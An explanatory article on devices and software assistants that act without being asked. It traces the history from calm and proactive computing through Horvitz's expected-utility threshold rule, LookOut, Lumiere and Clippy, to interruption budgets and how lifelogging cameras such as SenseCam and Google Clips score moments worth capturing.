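# Devices and assistants that decide for themselves when to act

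## What it means for a device to act unasked

Some cameras, thermostats and software assistants act without waiting for an instruction. *Automatic Photography with Google Clips* (Agarwala, 2018) describes a hands-free camera that saves a short video when its software scores the scene highly enough. The Nest Learning Thermostat revises its heating schedule based on people's adjustments, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants, called dots, that can detect that a television now costs $300 less than the user paid a few weeks ago and start a refund request once the user approves.

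An *unprompted action* is something a device does because it inferred that its user wanted it, with no command at that moment. The inference must be about what a person wants, so inferring the temperature of a room is not enough. Earlier setup does not count as a command at that moment. For example, an owner who switches on a thermostat's learning feature in March has not ordered it to lower the heat on a particular night in November.

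A camera that records when the user says "record" is clearly obeying a command. It is harder to tell whether a device is obeying or acting unasked when people communicate without quite meaning to. Abowd, Mynatt and Rodden (2002) observed that designers had traditionally treated input as explicit communication, and that better sensing was letting them count implicit actions as input too. Someone who tells a voice assistant "it's cold in here" has arguably given an order, and the assistant only has to work out which one. But a heater that turns on because a sensor detects someone shivering is acting unasked.

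A timer that starts the heating at half past six involves no guess about what its owner wants, because the owner picked the time. Some products combine a timer with a guess. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that picks topics unprompted, based on what it infers will interest the user. It researches them overnight and delivers the results on a schedule, once each morning. OpenAI wrote at the launch that it was exploring delivery "at the right moments throughout the day", which would make the timing a guess too.

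Users can also write their own rules. A *trigger-action rule* has the form "if this happens, do that", and the *trigger* is the event, state or inferred condition that sets off the action. One example is "if everyone has left the house, turn the heating down". A device may have to infer a good deal to follow this rule, since people leave their phones at home and motion sensors miss anyone who sits still. But it only has to infer where people are, because the owner has already decided what should happen when the house is empty.

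A motion-sensing light comes on without a command, but it falls outside the definition because it doesn't estimate what anyone wants. Its designer assumed that anyone moving in the dark wants light, and the sensor applies that assumption to everyone. A light that learned to stay off when one particular resident gets up at three in the morning would fall inside the definition. A smoke alarm is outside it because it responds to smoke regardless of what anyone nearby would prefer, and few people would want that changed. A phone's spam filter is inside, at least where it learns from the calls and messages its owner has rejected, because it infers that the owner does not want a call and silences it with no command about that call. This example is easy to overlook because the filter acts by keeping something away, and the owner may never find out that it did.

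### From sensing to feedback

Devices that act unprompted follow a common cycle. The device senses something, such as motion, sound or the text of an email. It infers what its user probably wants, decides whether the inference is strong enough to act on, and acts or does nothing. It then receives some reaction, which can change what it does next time.

Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of research on smart glasses, write most of this cycle as a single function. Without its time indices it reads:

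(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q; B)

On the right, o is the recent stream of observations from the glasses, s is stored context and memory, q is the wearer's intent, and B is the limits of weight, battery, heat and network. On the left are the results: y is whatever the glasses show or tell the wearer, s′ is the updated memory, and α is an optional action, such as a reminder or a call to another program. The definition of q is "explicit or inferred user intent", so q can be either an order or a guess. Treating the two alike is convenient for an engineer, but a wearer who gives an order wants something, even if the glasses misunderstand it, while a wearer whose intent is guessed may want nothing at all.

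A user's preferences can enter at each step in a different form. At the sensing step, the user chooses what the device may observe. For example, Pulse draws on Gmail and Google Calendar only after its user connects them. Zhang and colleagues include permissions and privacy policies in the observation o, along with the pictures and sound.

At the inferring step, the device uses evidence of the user's preferences. It may have a record of what this user has chosen, corrected or ignored. A new device has no such record, so its maker has to substitute other people's judgments and hope they apply to the new user.

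The deciding step needs a *threshold*, the probability or score above which the device acts. A person who hates interruptions wants a high one. Zhang and colleagues express something similar as a constrained problem, in which the glasses should be as useful as possible while delay, energy use, heat, privacy risk and "social disruption cost" each stay under a ceiling. Somebody has to choose the ceiling on social disruption, and that choice is a matter of preference.

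At the acting step, the user can help decide what form the action takes. The Nest thermostat, for instance, can change the schedule on its own or suggest the change.

The last step in the cycle is feedback, and some feedback is much easier to interpret than the rest. A thumbs-down on a Pulse card is fairly clear, but an unopened card could mean that the subject was dull or that the reader was busy. OpenAI reports that many of the college students who tried Pulse early began to find it useful once they told it what they wanted to see. This is weak evidence because the company gives no figures, but it suggests that the students could easily state interests that Pulse had not inferred from their chat history.

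### Counting the mistakes

A device that acts on a guess can be wrong by acting or by failing to act. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email its user opened and estimated whether the user would want to schedule something. Suppose a similar assistant reads 100 emails, and the user would welcome an offer to open the calendar for 20 of them. The assistant makes 25 offers, and 15 are welcome. It has therefore made 10 unwelcome offers and missed 5 that the user would have welcomed.

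| | User wanted an offer | User did not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant offered | 15 | 10 |
| Assistant did nothing | 5 | 70 |

The 10 unwelcome offers are *false alarms*, actions the user did not want. The 5 emails for which the user wanted an offer but got none are *misses*. *Precision* is the share of the device's actions that the user wanted, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of wanted actions that the device took, here 15 out of 20, or 75%.

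With a lower threshold, the assistant misses fewer meetings but makes more pointless interruptions. Suppose it now makes 40 offers, of which 18 are welcome. It has caught three more meetings and made twelve more pointless interruptions, so recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 45%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much an interruption bothers this user and how much a forgotten meeting matters to them, which neither percentage measures.

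The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of how useful an assistant is. The assistant in the table gets 85 emails out of 100 right, but a useless one that never offered anything would still get 80 right.

Users see every false alarm of this kind because each one appears on their screen, but they notice a miss only if they later realise that help would have been welcome. A device that learns only from complaints will therefore tend to become too quiet. With the spam filter, users notice the unwanted calls that get through, but they don't complain when it blocks a job offer because they never knew about the call.

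### Calm, proactive computing and the 1997 debate

Researchers were debating how much initiative computers should take well before computers could infer much. Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown, who worked at the research laboratory Xerox PARC, expected many small computers to surround each person. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996), they argued that these computers should stay out of the way so that people remain "serene and in control". They used the *periphery* of attention to mean what people are attuned to without explicitly attending to it. For example, a driver notices an odd engine noise at once, even when not listening to the engine. *Calm technology* moves easily between the periphery and the centre of attention. Their best-known example is the Dangling String, an eight-foot length of plastic that the artist Natalie Jeremijenko hung from a small motor in an office ceiling.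 Each bit of data passing through a nearby network cable made the motor twitch, so people along the corridor could see and hear how busy the network was without looking at a screen.

Weiser and Brown held that the individual, not the environment, must be in charge of what moves to the centre of attention. An assistant that messages first breaks that rule because it puts itself at the centre based on its own estimate. A thermostat that quietly revises its schedule is more serene, but it may leave its owner less in control if they discover the change on a cold morning. Weiser and Brown treated "serene" and "in control" as going together, but a device that acts unprompted can provide one without the other.

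In *Proactive Computing*, Tennenhouse (2000) put that year's output of processors at more than eight billion, of which only about 2% would go into the laptops, desktops and servers that most computer scientists focused on. The rest would go into vehicles, machines and buildings, with sensors to monitor their surroundings and actuators to change them. People could not attend to so many machines one by one, and many of the machines would have to respond faster than any person can. Tennenhouse therefore wanted to move people from inside the control loop to "above the loop", where they would supervise and set policy. Want, Pering and Tennenhouse (2003) also preferred human-supervised systems to both human-controlled and completely automatic ones.

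*Proactive computing* in this sense covers more than unprompted action. One of Tennenhouse's examples of a faster-than-human system is antilock braking, which does not infer what the driver wants because the driver has already pressed the pedal. His remark that a proactive system often changes the environment it senses does apply directly to unprompted action. If a thermostat warms a room at six based on a prediction of what its owner wants, the owner's adjustment at seven is partly a response to that prediction. Tennenhouse left delegation, safety and accountability outside the article's scope.

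Three years earlier, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) had publicly debated those questions in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, disagreeing over whether software should take the initiative on its user's behalf. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, defended *software agents*, programs that have information about a user's habits and interests, act without being asked, keep running while the user does other things, and adapt as the user's interests change. Letizia, an agent from her laboratory, scanned the pages linked from a web page and pointed out those that matched what its user had been reading.

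Maes argued that people have to delegate when their workload outgrows their attention. The computer of the 1970s held only what its user had put there, and its user was usually a professional. By 1997 computers gave access to a constantly changing web that nobody had organised, many users could not program a video recorder, and the number of tasks kept growing. Better interfaces would not remove the need to delegate, Maes said, because people do not want to do some jobs at all. She would not repair her own car engine even if it had a perfect interface. Her argument covers more than unprompted action, since it also applies to agents that follow their user's rules. Another of her agents, Kasbah, would for example sell a second-hand CD for a user who had told it to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months.

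Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended *direct manipulation*, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see results at once and can reverse what they did. He thought advocates of agents underrated people's ability to spot patterns by eye. When his group plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders, an unexpected line of points appeared that looked like a software bug. The points were drug arrests from one county, all processed on the same day, and Shneiderman doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to look for that. He also argued that people need to be able to predict what a system will do, because operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automation they are unsure of, even when it would have helped. He cared most about responsibility, and said that people who feel in control will answer for the outcome,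 while talk of intelligent agents encourages everyone to blame the computer.

Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph the debate, and most of the pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed the photographer, himself for giving no instructions, and the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

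Maes and Shneiderman both made concessions. Maes said that agents complement good interfaces, that users must be able to understand and bypass them, and that she had chosen problems where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software beneath the surface as long as what the user sees stays predictable, much as a car engine adjusts itself while the pedal works as it always did. His concession does not cover a learning thermostat, because its owner bought it to change how it behaves, not to keep its behavior the same.

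Neither side settled the matter with data, and Shneiderman ended by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks. Two years later Horvitz proposed combining the approaches. He blamed agents' problems on poor guesses about users' goals, little weighing of benefits against drawbacks, bad timing, and too few ways for users to guide the software or repair its results. The industry has since moved towards Maes's position. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*, Altman, whose company sells AI products, expects software that runs constantly in the background to follow chatbots and agents. His forecast doesn't resolve the problems Horvitz identified.

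How can people specify when a device should act, in terms that they understand and the device can follow? People will never write down much of what they want, so how can the device learn it from their behavior? How can anyone check that the device acts when, and only when, its user would want it to?

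## Acting, asking or waiting: the expected-utility rule

One way to specify when a device should act is to assign a number to each possible outcome and have the device use those numbers to calculate whether to act. Horvitz proposed such a rule in 1999 and built it into LookOut, his email-scheduling program. Researchers still start from this rule. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of proactive assistants, credits this line of work with "the sharpest early statement of the activation problem", the problem of when to take the initiative.

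### The threshold

The rule concerns a goal, G, that the user may or may not have. For LookOut, G was to schedule something or see the calendar after opening an email. The device uses evidence, E, which in this case was the text of the email, to estimate p(G|E), the probability that the user has the goal given that evidence. It can take an action, A, or do nothing. Each of the four possible outcomes has a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user.

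| | User has the goal | User does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Device acts | u(A, G) | u(A, not G), a false alarm |
| Device does nothing | u(not A, G), a miss | u(not A, not G) |

The *expected utility* of a choice is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by how probable they are. Writing p for p(G|E):

Expected utility of acting = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)

Expected utility of doing nothing = p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)

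The device should choose the option with the higher expected utility. Plotted against p, each option's expected utility is a straight line, and the two lines cross at a probability that Horvitz calls p*. The device should act if p is above p* and do nothing if it is below.

To find p*, let b be what the user gains when the device gives wanted help, u(A, G) − u(not A, G). Let c be what the user loses through a false alarm, u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G). The two expected utilities are equal when p × b = (1 − p) × c, which gives

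p* = c / (b + c)

So the threshold depends only on how bad a false alarm is compared with how good wanted help is. If they matter equally, the device should act whenever the chance that help is wanted is above 50%. Someone who sets the threshold at 90% is in effect treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as wanted help is good.

In an invented example, an assistant can open the calendar when an email arrives, with u(A, G) = 1, u(A, not G) = 0.2, u(not A, G) = 0.4 and u(not A, not G) = 0.8. Both b and c are 0.6, so p* is 0.5.

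The utilities can change from minute to minute. Horvitz points out that a user in a hurry suffers more when help doesn't come. If this lowers u(not A, G) from 0.4 to 0.1, p* falls to 0.4. A bigger screen also lowers the threshold, because an unwanted calendar window is less likely to cover what the user is looking at. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating hard on something else.

### Asking first

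Horvitz adds a third option, asking the user, which he labels D for dialogue and gives its own utilities, u(D, G) and u(D, not G). An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but someone who wants the action would rather have it straight away than answer a question first. Asking is therefore often best at middling probabilities, which replaces the single threshold with two, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting.

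Suppose that in the invented example u(D, G) = 0.8 and u(D, not G) = 0.65. Comparing doing nothing with asking, the user gains 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 from a welcome question and loses 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15 from an unwelcome one:

Threshold for asking = 0.15 / (0.4 + 0.15) ≈ 0.27

Comparing asking with acting, the user gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the device skips the question and is right, and loses 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 if it skips the question and is wrong:

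Threshold for acting = 0.45 / (0.2 + 0.45) ≈ 0.69

The assistant waits below about 27%, asks between there and about 69%, and acts above that. If the user is absorbed in other work and u(A, not G) falls to 0, the threshold for acting rises to 0.65 / 0.85, or about 76%. The threshold for asking stays at about 27%, which seems wrong, since absorbed people dislike questions too. If u(D, not G) also falls, from 0.65 to 0.5, the assistant should ask only between about 43% and 71%. If questions become unpleasant enough, the range for asking disappears, leaving a single threshold between waiting and acting.

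Recent papers add more options. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) has four: stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering something the user can reject, such as a draft, while acting means using tools, committing resources or changing something outside the conversation. That distinction mattered less for LookOut, whose actions were mostly opening a window. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) restates the rule for programming assistants, which can notify the developer, ask a question, draft something or stay silent. In this version, the assistant should choose silence whenever no other option is worth the interruption.

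### LookOut

LookOut worked inside Microsoft Outlook. Its probability estimates came from a linear support vector machine, a text classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weigh a text's features and sort it into one of two groups. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, 500 relevant to scheduling and 500 not. It could then keep learning from its user: if someone opened the calendar within a set time of reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example.

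When the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check. If a colleague had written yesterday to suggest meeting "tomorrow", it filled in today's date. At lower probabilities it asked first. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away".

Users could enter their own utilities and let LookOut compute the thresholds for asking and acting, or set those thresholds themselves. They could also stop it from acting unprompted and have it show a red check mark whenever it would have done something. This was an easy way to find out how good its guesses were before letting it interrupt.

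A correct guess can still come too early, while the user is reading. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they called up LookOut themselves. The wait increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. He plots one user's data, in which all the waits are within ten seconds. LookOut used a standard version of this *dwell-time* model to delay its offers, and could also fit a new one to its own user's habits. It took the timings from occasions when the user had started LookOut by hand, so its own interruptions did not distort them.

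If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if it calculated that the user probably wanted help, or if it detected the user saying "hmmm".

Horvitz gives no figures on how often people welcomed LookOut's offers or whether LookOut saved them time. His paper is good evidence that an ordinary office program could run the rule, but it offers none that people benefited.

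He also used LookOut to illustrate twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. Four restate the rule's reasoning: software should allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, consider their attention, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and ask when a question would resolve something important. Under another four, it should offer automation that is better than doing the job by hand, be polite, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

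The remaining four are about poor guesses. Users should be able to easily start the service when it has missed something and stop it when it is unwelcome. A bad guess should cause them little trouble, which is why LookOut's questions went away by themselves. The software should do less when its guess is less certain, so when LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Finally, users should be able to finish or correct what the software started.

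These principles also affect the threshold. In the invented example, reducing the loss from a false alarm from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers p* from 0.5 to 0.33, so a device that is easy to dismiss can justifiably act on weaker guesses. Making the service easy to start by hand raises the threshold for acting unasked, because misses become less serious.

### How Lumiere became the paperclip

Horvitz and several colleagues at Microsoft Research had started work in 1993 on an earlier assistant, Lumière, designed to work out what help people needed with programs such as the spreadsheet Excel. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how they began with a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. Experts in another room watched volunteers' screens and typed advice to them, without knowing what tasks the volunteers had to do.

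The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they found it hard, and their bad advice did harm. Volunteers took it seriously even though they knew the help system was experimental. They began trying the features it mentioned, which the experts took as confirmation of their guess, so they gave more of the same advice. With practice the experts became more cautious and began to phrase their advice conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x". A device that learns from its user's reactions could make the same mistake, treating behavior that its own advice caused as evidence that it had guessed correctly.

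The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. It used a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of related things depend on one another. For example, a user who needs help is likely to pause, but so is a distracted user, so a pause alone is ambiguous. In one demonstration, the user searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and then stopped. Together, these actions raised the probability that the user needed help above the threshold.

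A small window then offered help. It had a slider that changed the threshold, running from "bother me less" to "bother me more". In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz calls this a "volume control" for interruptions. If the user ignored the window, it closed with the words "Sorry for the Bother..." and Lumiere did not offer help again until its best guesses about the problem had changed.

Microsoft released the Office Assistant with Office 97 in January 1997. Its default character was a paperclip named Clippit, usually called Clippy. According to Technologizer's *Bob and Beyond* (2010), the Office team reused the code of Microsoft Bob, an unsuccessful consumer program built around cartoon guides, and Horvitz's prototype helped prompt them to do so.

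Horvitz and colleagues list what the product left out. The Assistant could consider thousands of possible goals in each Office program, but it used only the user's last few simple actions. It kept no lasting record of the user's skill, and when the user typed a question, it did not take into account what they had just been doing. It did not use the probability that the user needed help to decide when to offer it, and its Bayesian guesses appeared only when the user asked for them.

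Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gives an example of such a guess in Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*. A user who chose Print, cancelled, chose Print again and then clicked on the character would get suggestions about printing.

The unprompted tips came from a fairly simple set of rules that the Office team had added. Horvitz says the researchers worried when they heard of this plan, because they thought the tips would distract people. The most notorious rule offered help with writing a letter when someone began a document with "Dear", a name and the Return key. Like a motion-sensing light, it applied its designers' assumption, in this case that anyone writing a letter would want help. It didn't estimate what the particular user wanted, so there was no threshold to raise, although users could switch the Assistant off.

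In Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy*, Sinofsky calls the letter tip "really the mistake". He adds that users who accepted it got a very complicated series of screens, full of options that mostly went unused. This makes the interruption even harder to justify under Horvitz's rule, because if the help leaves the user hardly better off than writing the letter alone, the benefit b is close to zero and the threshold p* is close to 1.

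Sinofsky doesn't accept that more of the Bayesian technology would have saved Clippy. He writes that the technology "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. He may be right, but Clippy's failure isn't evidence for this, because Clippy never used the technology to decide when to appear.

Luke Swartz studied users' complaints about Clippy for his Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*. He found that people's responses depended on what they took the character to be, how it looked and whether it behaved politely. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that he thought Clippy's main fault was its tip about writing letters, and that he wanted such characters to leave users feeling in control. One student told the newspaper that he had "learned how to write letters in grade two". A user quoted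 in *Microsoft Gives Clippy the Ax* (Dyck, 2001) found Clippy "condescending and pedantic".

According to the researchers' 1998 account, Clippy's interruptions of letter-writers were not decided by a Bayesian program, though many people believe they were. In 1997, the year of the launch, Horvitz was already playing down the Assistant's intelligence to Salon, which described it as guessing from keywords what users were asking about. Horvitz's project page confirms the cruder rules and the researchers' unease, but it gives no support for the story that Microsoft had a Bayesian trigger ready and replaced it because it was too cautious.

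Microsoft (2001) announced that Clippy would be off by default in Office XP and that users could turn it back on, so Dyck's later report that Office XP would not include it at all was wrong. Sinofsky wrote years later that Microsoft still received letters from people who loved "the little guy". Microsoft also helped to spread the complaints about Clippy. WNYC Studios' *Mr. Clippy* (2001) broadcast some that came from a website the company had set up to promote Office XP.

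*Be Quiet?*, by Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, examined whether people disliked interruptions themselves or only bad ones. The study gave 49 students an unfamiliar text editor and a document to correct. Some had a printed manual, some an on-screen talking head that answered questions, and some a talking head that also made suggestions. A hidden person controlled the talking heads, so the help was competent. The assistant suggested each command at most once, and only if the student had neither used it nor asked about it.

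The students took about as long in all three groups: 874 seconds with the proactive assistant, 869 with the one that only answered, and 805 with the manual. Those with either assistant felt strongly that its help was valuable, which is evidence against the idea that people can't stand unrequested advice. But the study covered only a single session with beginners, who need more help than experienced users.

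### What the rule takes for granted

The rule gives the right answer if the probabilities are accurate, the utilities are known, only one person is affected and each decision is independent of the others, but in practice all four conditions are doubtful.

Accurate here means *calibrated*, so the user should want the calendar for about 70% of the messages to which LookOut gives a 70% chance. LookOut may not be calibrated, because half of its training messages were relevant to scheduling, and the share of relevant messages in a real inbox (the *base rate*) is probably much lower. If the base rate is one in five, a classifier whose probabilities assume one in two would give 70% to a message that should get about 37%. In the invented example, the assistant would then act when it should only have asked.

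This is easy to correct once someone knows the base rate, and LookOut kept learning from its user's mail, which should have helped. Letting users set the threshold also helps when a device's scores are always too high in the same way, because they can move the slider until the device acts when they want it to, without knowing why that works. But moving the slider can't correct scores that are too high for some kinds of message and too low for others, and finding such errors takes proper testing.

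The utilities are harder to defend, since nobody knows that an unwanted calendar window is worth 0.2. But the device doesn't need all four numbers, only the ratio of c to b, which people can express by moving a slider until the device bothers them about the right amount. The device can also infer the user's tastes. Hui and Boutilier (2006), in *Who's Asking For Help?*, proposed a probabilistic model of the user because people's needs and their preferences for interaction are both uncertain.

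Averaging over that uncertainty is a reasonable start. Suppose that half of an assistant's users would put u(A, not G) at 0.2 and the other half at 0. Using the average, 0.1, the threshold for acting rather than doing nothing is about 0.54. The right thresholds for the two groups are 0.50 and 0.57, so using the average does little harm. It does much more harm when users differ widely, and then it is worth learning which kind of user the assistant has.

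"The user has the goal" also fails to distinguish needing help from being willing to accept it. Lumiere's volunteers accepted plenty of advice they did not need. *PRISM* (2026), a method for proactive assistants, estimates the two separately. It counts an offer that the user would reject as a false alarm, and silence as a mistake only when the user needed help and would have accepted it. If both mistakes are equally bad and the need is certain, the assistant should speak when acceptance is at least 50% likely. If the need is only 50% likely, it should speak only when acceptance is at least 67% likely.

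The rule also includes only one person's utilities. That suits an offer on someone's own screen, but not a heater in a shared living room, where one person may want it on when another doesn't. In principle a device could add up everyone's utilities, but someone would first have to decide how much each person counts, which the rule doesn't specify.

### The tenth interruption of the day

Perhaps the rule's most serious weakness is that it treats each decision separately. The tenth interruption of a day usually does more harm than the first, because the user has already lost time and patience to the other nine. The user may also have stopped reading the offers, which makes even a good one less useful.

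Suppose the device in the invented example can't ask, and each interruption lowers the value of acting by 0.02 for every earlier interruption that day, whether or not the user wants the help. Nothing is subtracted for the first interruption, so p* is 0.5. For the tenth, 0.18 is subtracted, so wanted help is worth 0.82 instead of 1, a false alarm is worth 0.02 instead of 0.2, and p* rises to 0.65.

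Suppose that ten emails arrive, each with a 55% chance that the user wants the calendar. The original rule considers each email separately and favors acting every time, because the expected utility of acting is 0.64 and that of doing nothing is 0.58. The gain is 0.06 per email, or 0.6 over the day, but the extra losses add up to 0.9, so the user ends the day 0.3 worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. The assistant should have acted three times and then stopped, for a total gain of 0.12.

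Raising the threshold as the day goes on would fix this example, but not the general problem. Each interruption makes later ones more disruptive, so the assistant should account for that effect before it interrupts. If it expects an email this afternoon that is 95% likely to be about a meeting, it has a reason not to interrupt the user this morning about one that is 55% likely to be.

Lumiere and the assistant in the text-editor experiment both dealt with this crudely, by limiting repeated offers. Some recent researchers use budgets instead. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits the number of times that an assistant may ask its user something after the initial request. Within that limit, the assistant tries to maximise

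U = R − λA

where R is the reward for doing the task well, A is the cost to the user's attention, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. A count alone would treat a quick yes-or-no question the same as one that takes ten minutes to answer, so A also includes surcharges that depend on how demanding and how justified each request is. *Proactive Service Agents* gives interruption, questioning and loss of privacy separate budgets, which either the user or an institution can set.

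Under a fixed limit, an assistant that has used up its questions by three o'clock can't ask about a flight that the airline cancels at four. A penalty on using the person's attention, like λ, works better because the assistant can still ask when something is important enough to outweigh the penalty. But it brings back the problem of having to know the person's utilities, since few people could say what λ is for them, and it probably differs between nine in the morning and the end of a bad day.

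## Salience: how a camera chooses what to capture

A camera that chooses when to record must estimate how much a moment matters to its owner, which is called the moment's *salience*. LookOut's guesses could be checked against whether its user opened the calendar, but the camera has no such event to predict, and its owner may not know for years how much a moment matters.

Designers have based salience on bodily arousal, change in the scene, what people in general find interesting, and what the particular owner will want to keep. At a child's birthday party, each of these could favor a different moment: everyone jumping when a tray drops, the room going dark when the cake comes in, the child blowing out the candles, or a grandfather folding napkins, which the parents may end up treasuring because he died that winter. Owners buy the camera to capture what they themselves will want to keep, but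 no sensor measures that, so designers have to work from substitutes.

### Startles, doorways and handshakes

StartleCam (1998), from the MIT Media Laboratory, combined a wearable video camera with skin sensors and a computer in a rucksack, and saved video when the sensors indicated that the wearer was startled. A startled person sweats slightly, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. Healey (1999), in *The Skin Conductivity Response*, puts the delay between the event and the rise in conductance at one to three seconds. A camera that began recording only at the rise would miss what startled the wearer, so the camera has to keep the last few seconds of video in memory.

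Healey (1999) describes a detector, for another study, whose software smooths the signal, takes the difference between successive readings and triggers when that difference passes a threshold. It responds to how fast conductance rises, regardless of the starting level. For StartleCam, Healey suggested two thresholds. A small response would store the video, while a large one, more typical of danger, would transmit it to what the project called a SafetyNet.

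Startle responses turned out to be an unreliable trigger for a camera. When researchers repeated a startling noise, one person responded all three times and another only the first time. People also show startle responses when nothing has happened, so even a perfect detector would produce false alarms. And many moments people want to remember, such as a baby falling asleep, don't startle them.

SenseCam, which Microsoft researchers in Cambridge designed to hang from the neck, used changes in the scene instead. *Passive Capture and Ensuing Issues for a Personal Lifetime Store* (Gemmell, Williams and colleagues, 2004) describes the first prototypes. The researchers wanted a picture of each room the wearer entered and found that they could detect a doorway from the change in light, so the camera took a picture whenever the light level doubled or halved from one second to the next. It also had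 a heat sensor, like those in burglar alarms, which triggered a picture when someone passed in front. The wearer's own movements kept setting off this sensor, so the researchers made the camera ignore it unless the camera was fairly steady.

About half of the pictures that the motion sensor triggered were blurred. The researchers then made the camera wait after any trigger until it was turning at less than 20 degrees a second, and the share of blurred pictures fell below 10%. *SenseCam* (Hodges, Williams and colleagues, 2006) describes a version that also responded to changes in sound level and took a picture anyway if about 30 seconds passed without one. The camera logged the reason for every picture, so its owner could look it up.

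SenseCam's designers assumed that a new room or a new person was worth a picture, whoever was wearing the camera. The camera did not infer what its wearer wanted, so it was more like a motion-sensing light than a learning thermostat. Someone who walks in and out of a dim corridor all day would get dozens of pictures of the corridor. During a long conversation at one table, where the light and temperature stay the same, the camera might take pictures only when its timer triggered it.

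InSense, a wearable system from MIT and ETH Zurich (2006), came closer to estimating the wearer's own interest. It used motion sensors on the hip and wrist, a microphone and the nearest wifi access point to work out what the wearer was doing, and gave each activity points. One of the designers set the points to suit his own preferences. Shaking hands, clapping and laughter were worth five, eating or talking two, and typing or driving nothing. A change of activity or place added half a point, and every two minutes without a picture added one. When the total reached five, the system took a picture, recorded some sound and reset the points for changes and waiting. The designers thought they could work out another wearer's points by asking that person to rate their own pictures.

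InSense took a picture as the designer left a supermarket, which reset the score to zero just before his four-minute bicycle ride home. The ride earned two points for the time, half a point for the change and one for being outdoors, too few for a picture. Back at work, InSense took a dozen pictures of his laptop, mostly because two people were talking nearby and the system gave points for speech whether or not it involved him.

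The designers compared 114 pictures InSense took during a three-hour session with a similar number taken at regular intervals, and asked people which set was more interesting. The InSense set got 26 of the 28 votes. However, the voters were judging pictures from someone else's session, and they mentioned that the InSense set had fewer laptops and more people in it, which anyone might prefer. The test therefore supports InSense as a measure of general interest but provides little evidence about whether it found what its wearer wanted.

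### How Google Clips scored a moment

Google Clips, a camera about two inches square with no screen or microphone, went on sale in February 2018 for $249. It saved clips about seven seconds long. Google aimed it at parents and pet owners, who tend to be missing from their own pictures and whose children and pets often stop doing something charming as soon as a phone comes out.

The team first had to decide what a good moment looked like. According to Google Design's *The UX of AI*, they hired a documentary filmmaker, a photojournalist and a fine-arts photographer, and hoped at first to show the software beautiful footage and have it find more. This was too ambitious, and the software also needed plain examples of bad footage, such as the inside of a handbag or a finger over the lens.

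Agarwala, who worked on the camera's software, explains that Google needed to rate moments on a continuous scale from terrible to perfect. A professional's selection of the best moments doesn't show how good the rest of the video is. Google therefore split over 1,000 videos into short segments, showed people randomly chosen pairs and asked which segment they preferred. It collected more than 50 million of these choices.

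Google used pairs because people were very consistent when choosing between two segments, but less so when giving each a score. One person's seven out of ten may be another's five, even if they agree about which segment is better. Agarwala doesn't specify how Google turned the choices into scores. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives segments A and B scores a and b such that

Chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

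If people prefer segment A to segment B 73% of the time, A's score is about 1 higher than B's. If they also prefer B to C 73% of the time, A's score is about 2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that people would prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. With enough overlapping pairs, every segment can be scored on the same scale.

A choice between two segments doesn't show whether either is worth keeping, since people can pick the better of two clips of an empty hallway. The scores also combine everyone's tastes, so if most people prefer toddlers to dogs, a toddler scores higher even for a camera owner who has a dog and no toddler.

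Next, the camera had to predict these scores from what it saw, without sending pictures to Google. Google already had large recognition models that could apply more than 27,000 labels to a picture, but they were far too big for the camera. The photographers chose a few hundred labels they thought relevant, and Google added the labels that correlated best with people's preferences. It then trained a compact model to imitate the large models' confidence in each of these labels.

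Another simple model turned the labels into a score for each frame. It used piecewise linear regression, in which the relationship between a label's strength and the score is a series of straight lines with different slopes. A segment's *moment score* was the average of its frame scores. Google fitted the model so that the segment people had preferred got the higher moment score as often as possible.

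Averaging favors steadily pleasant clips over clips with a brief surprise. Suppose a seven-second clip has one wonderful second that scores 0.9 and six dull ones that score 0.3. Its moment score is about 0.39, so it ranks below a clip that scores 0.45 throughout, although many parents would prefer the wonderful second.

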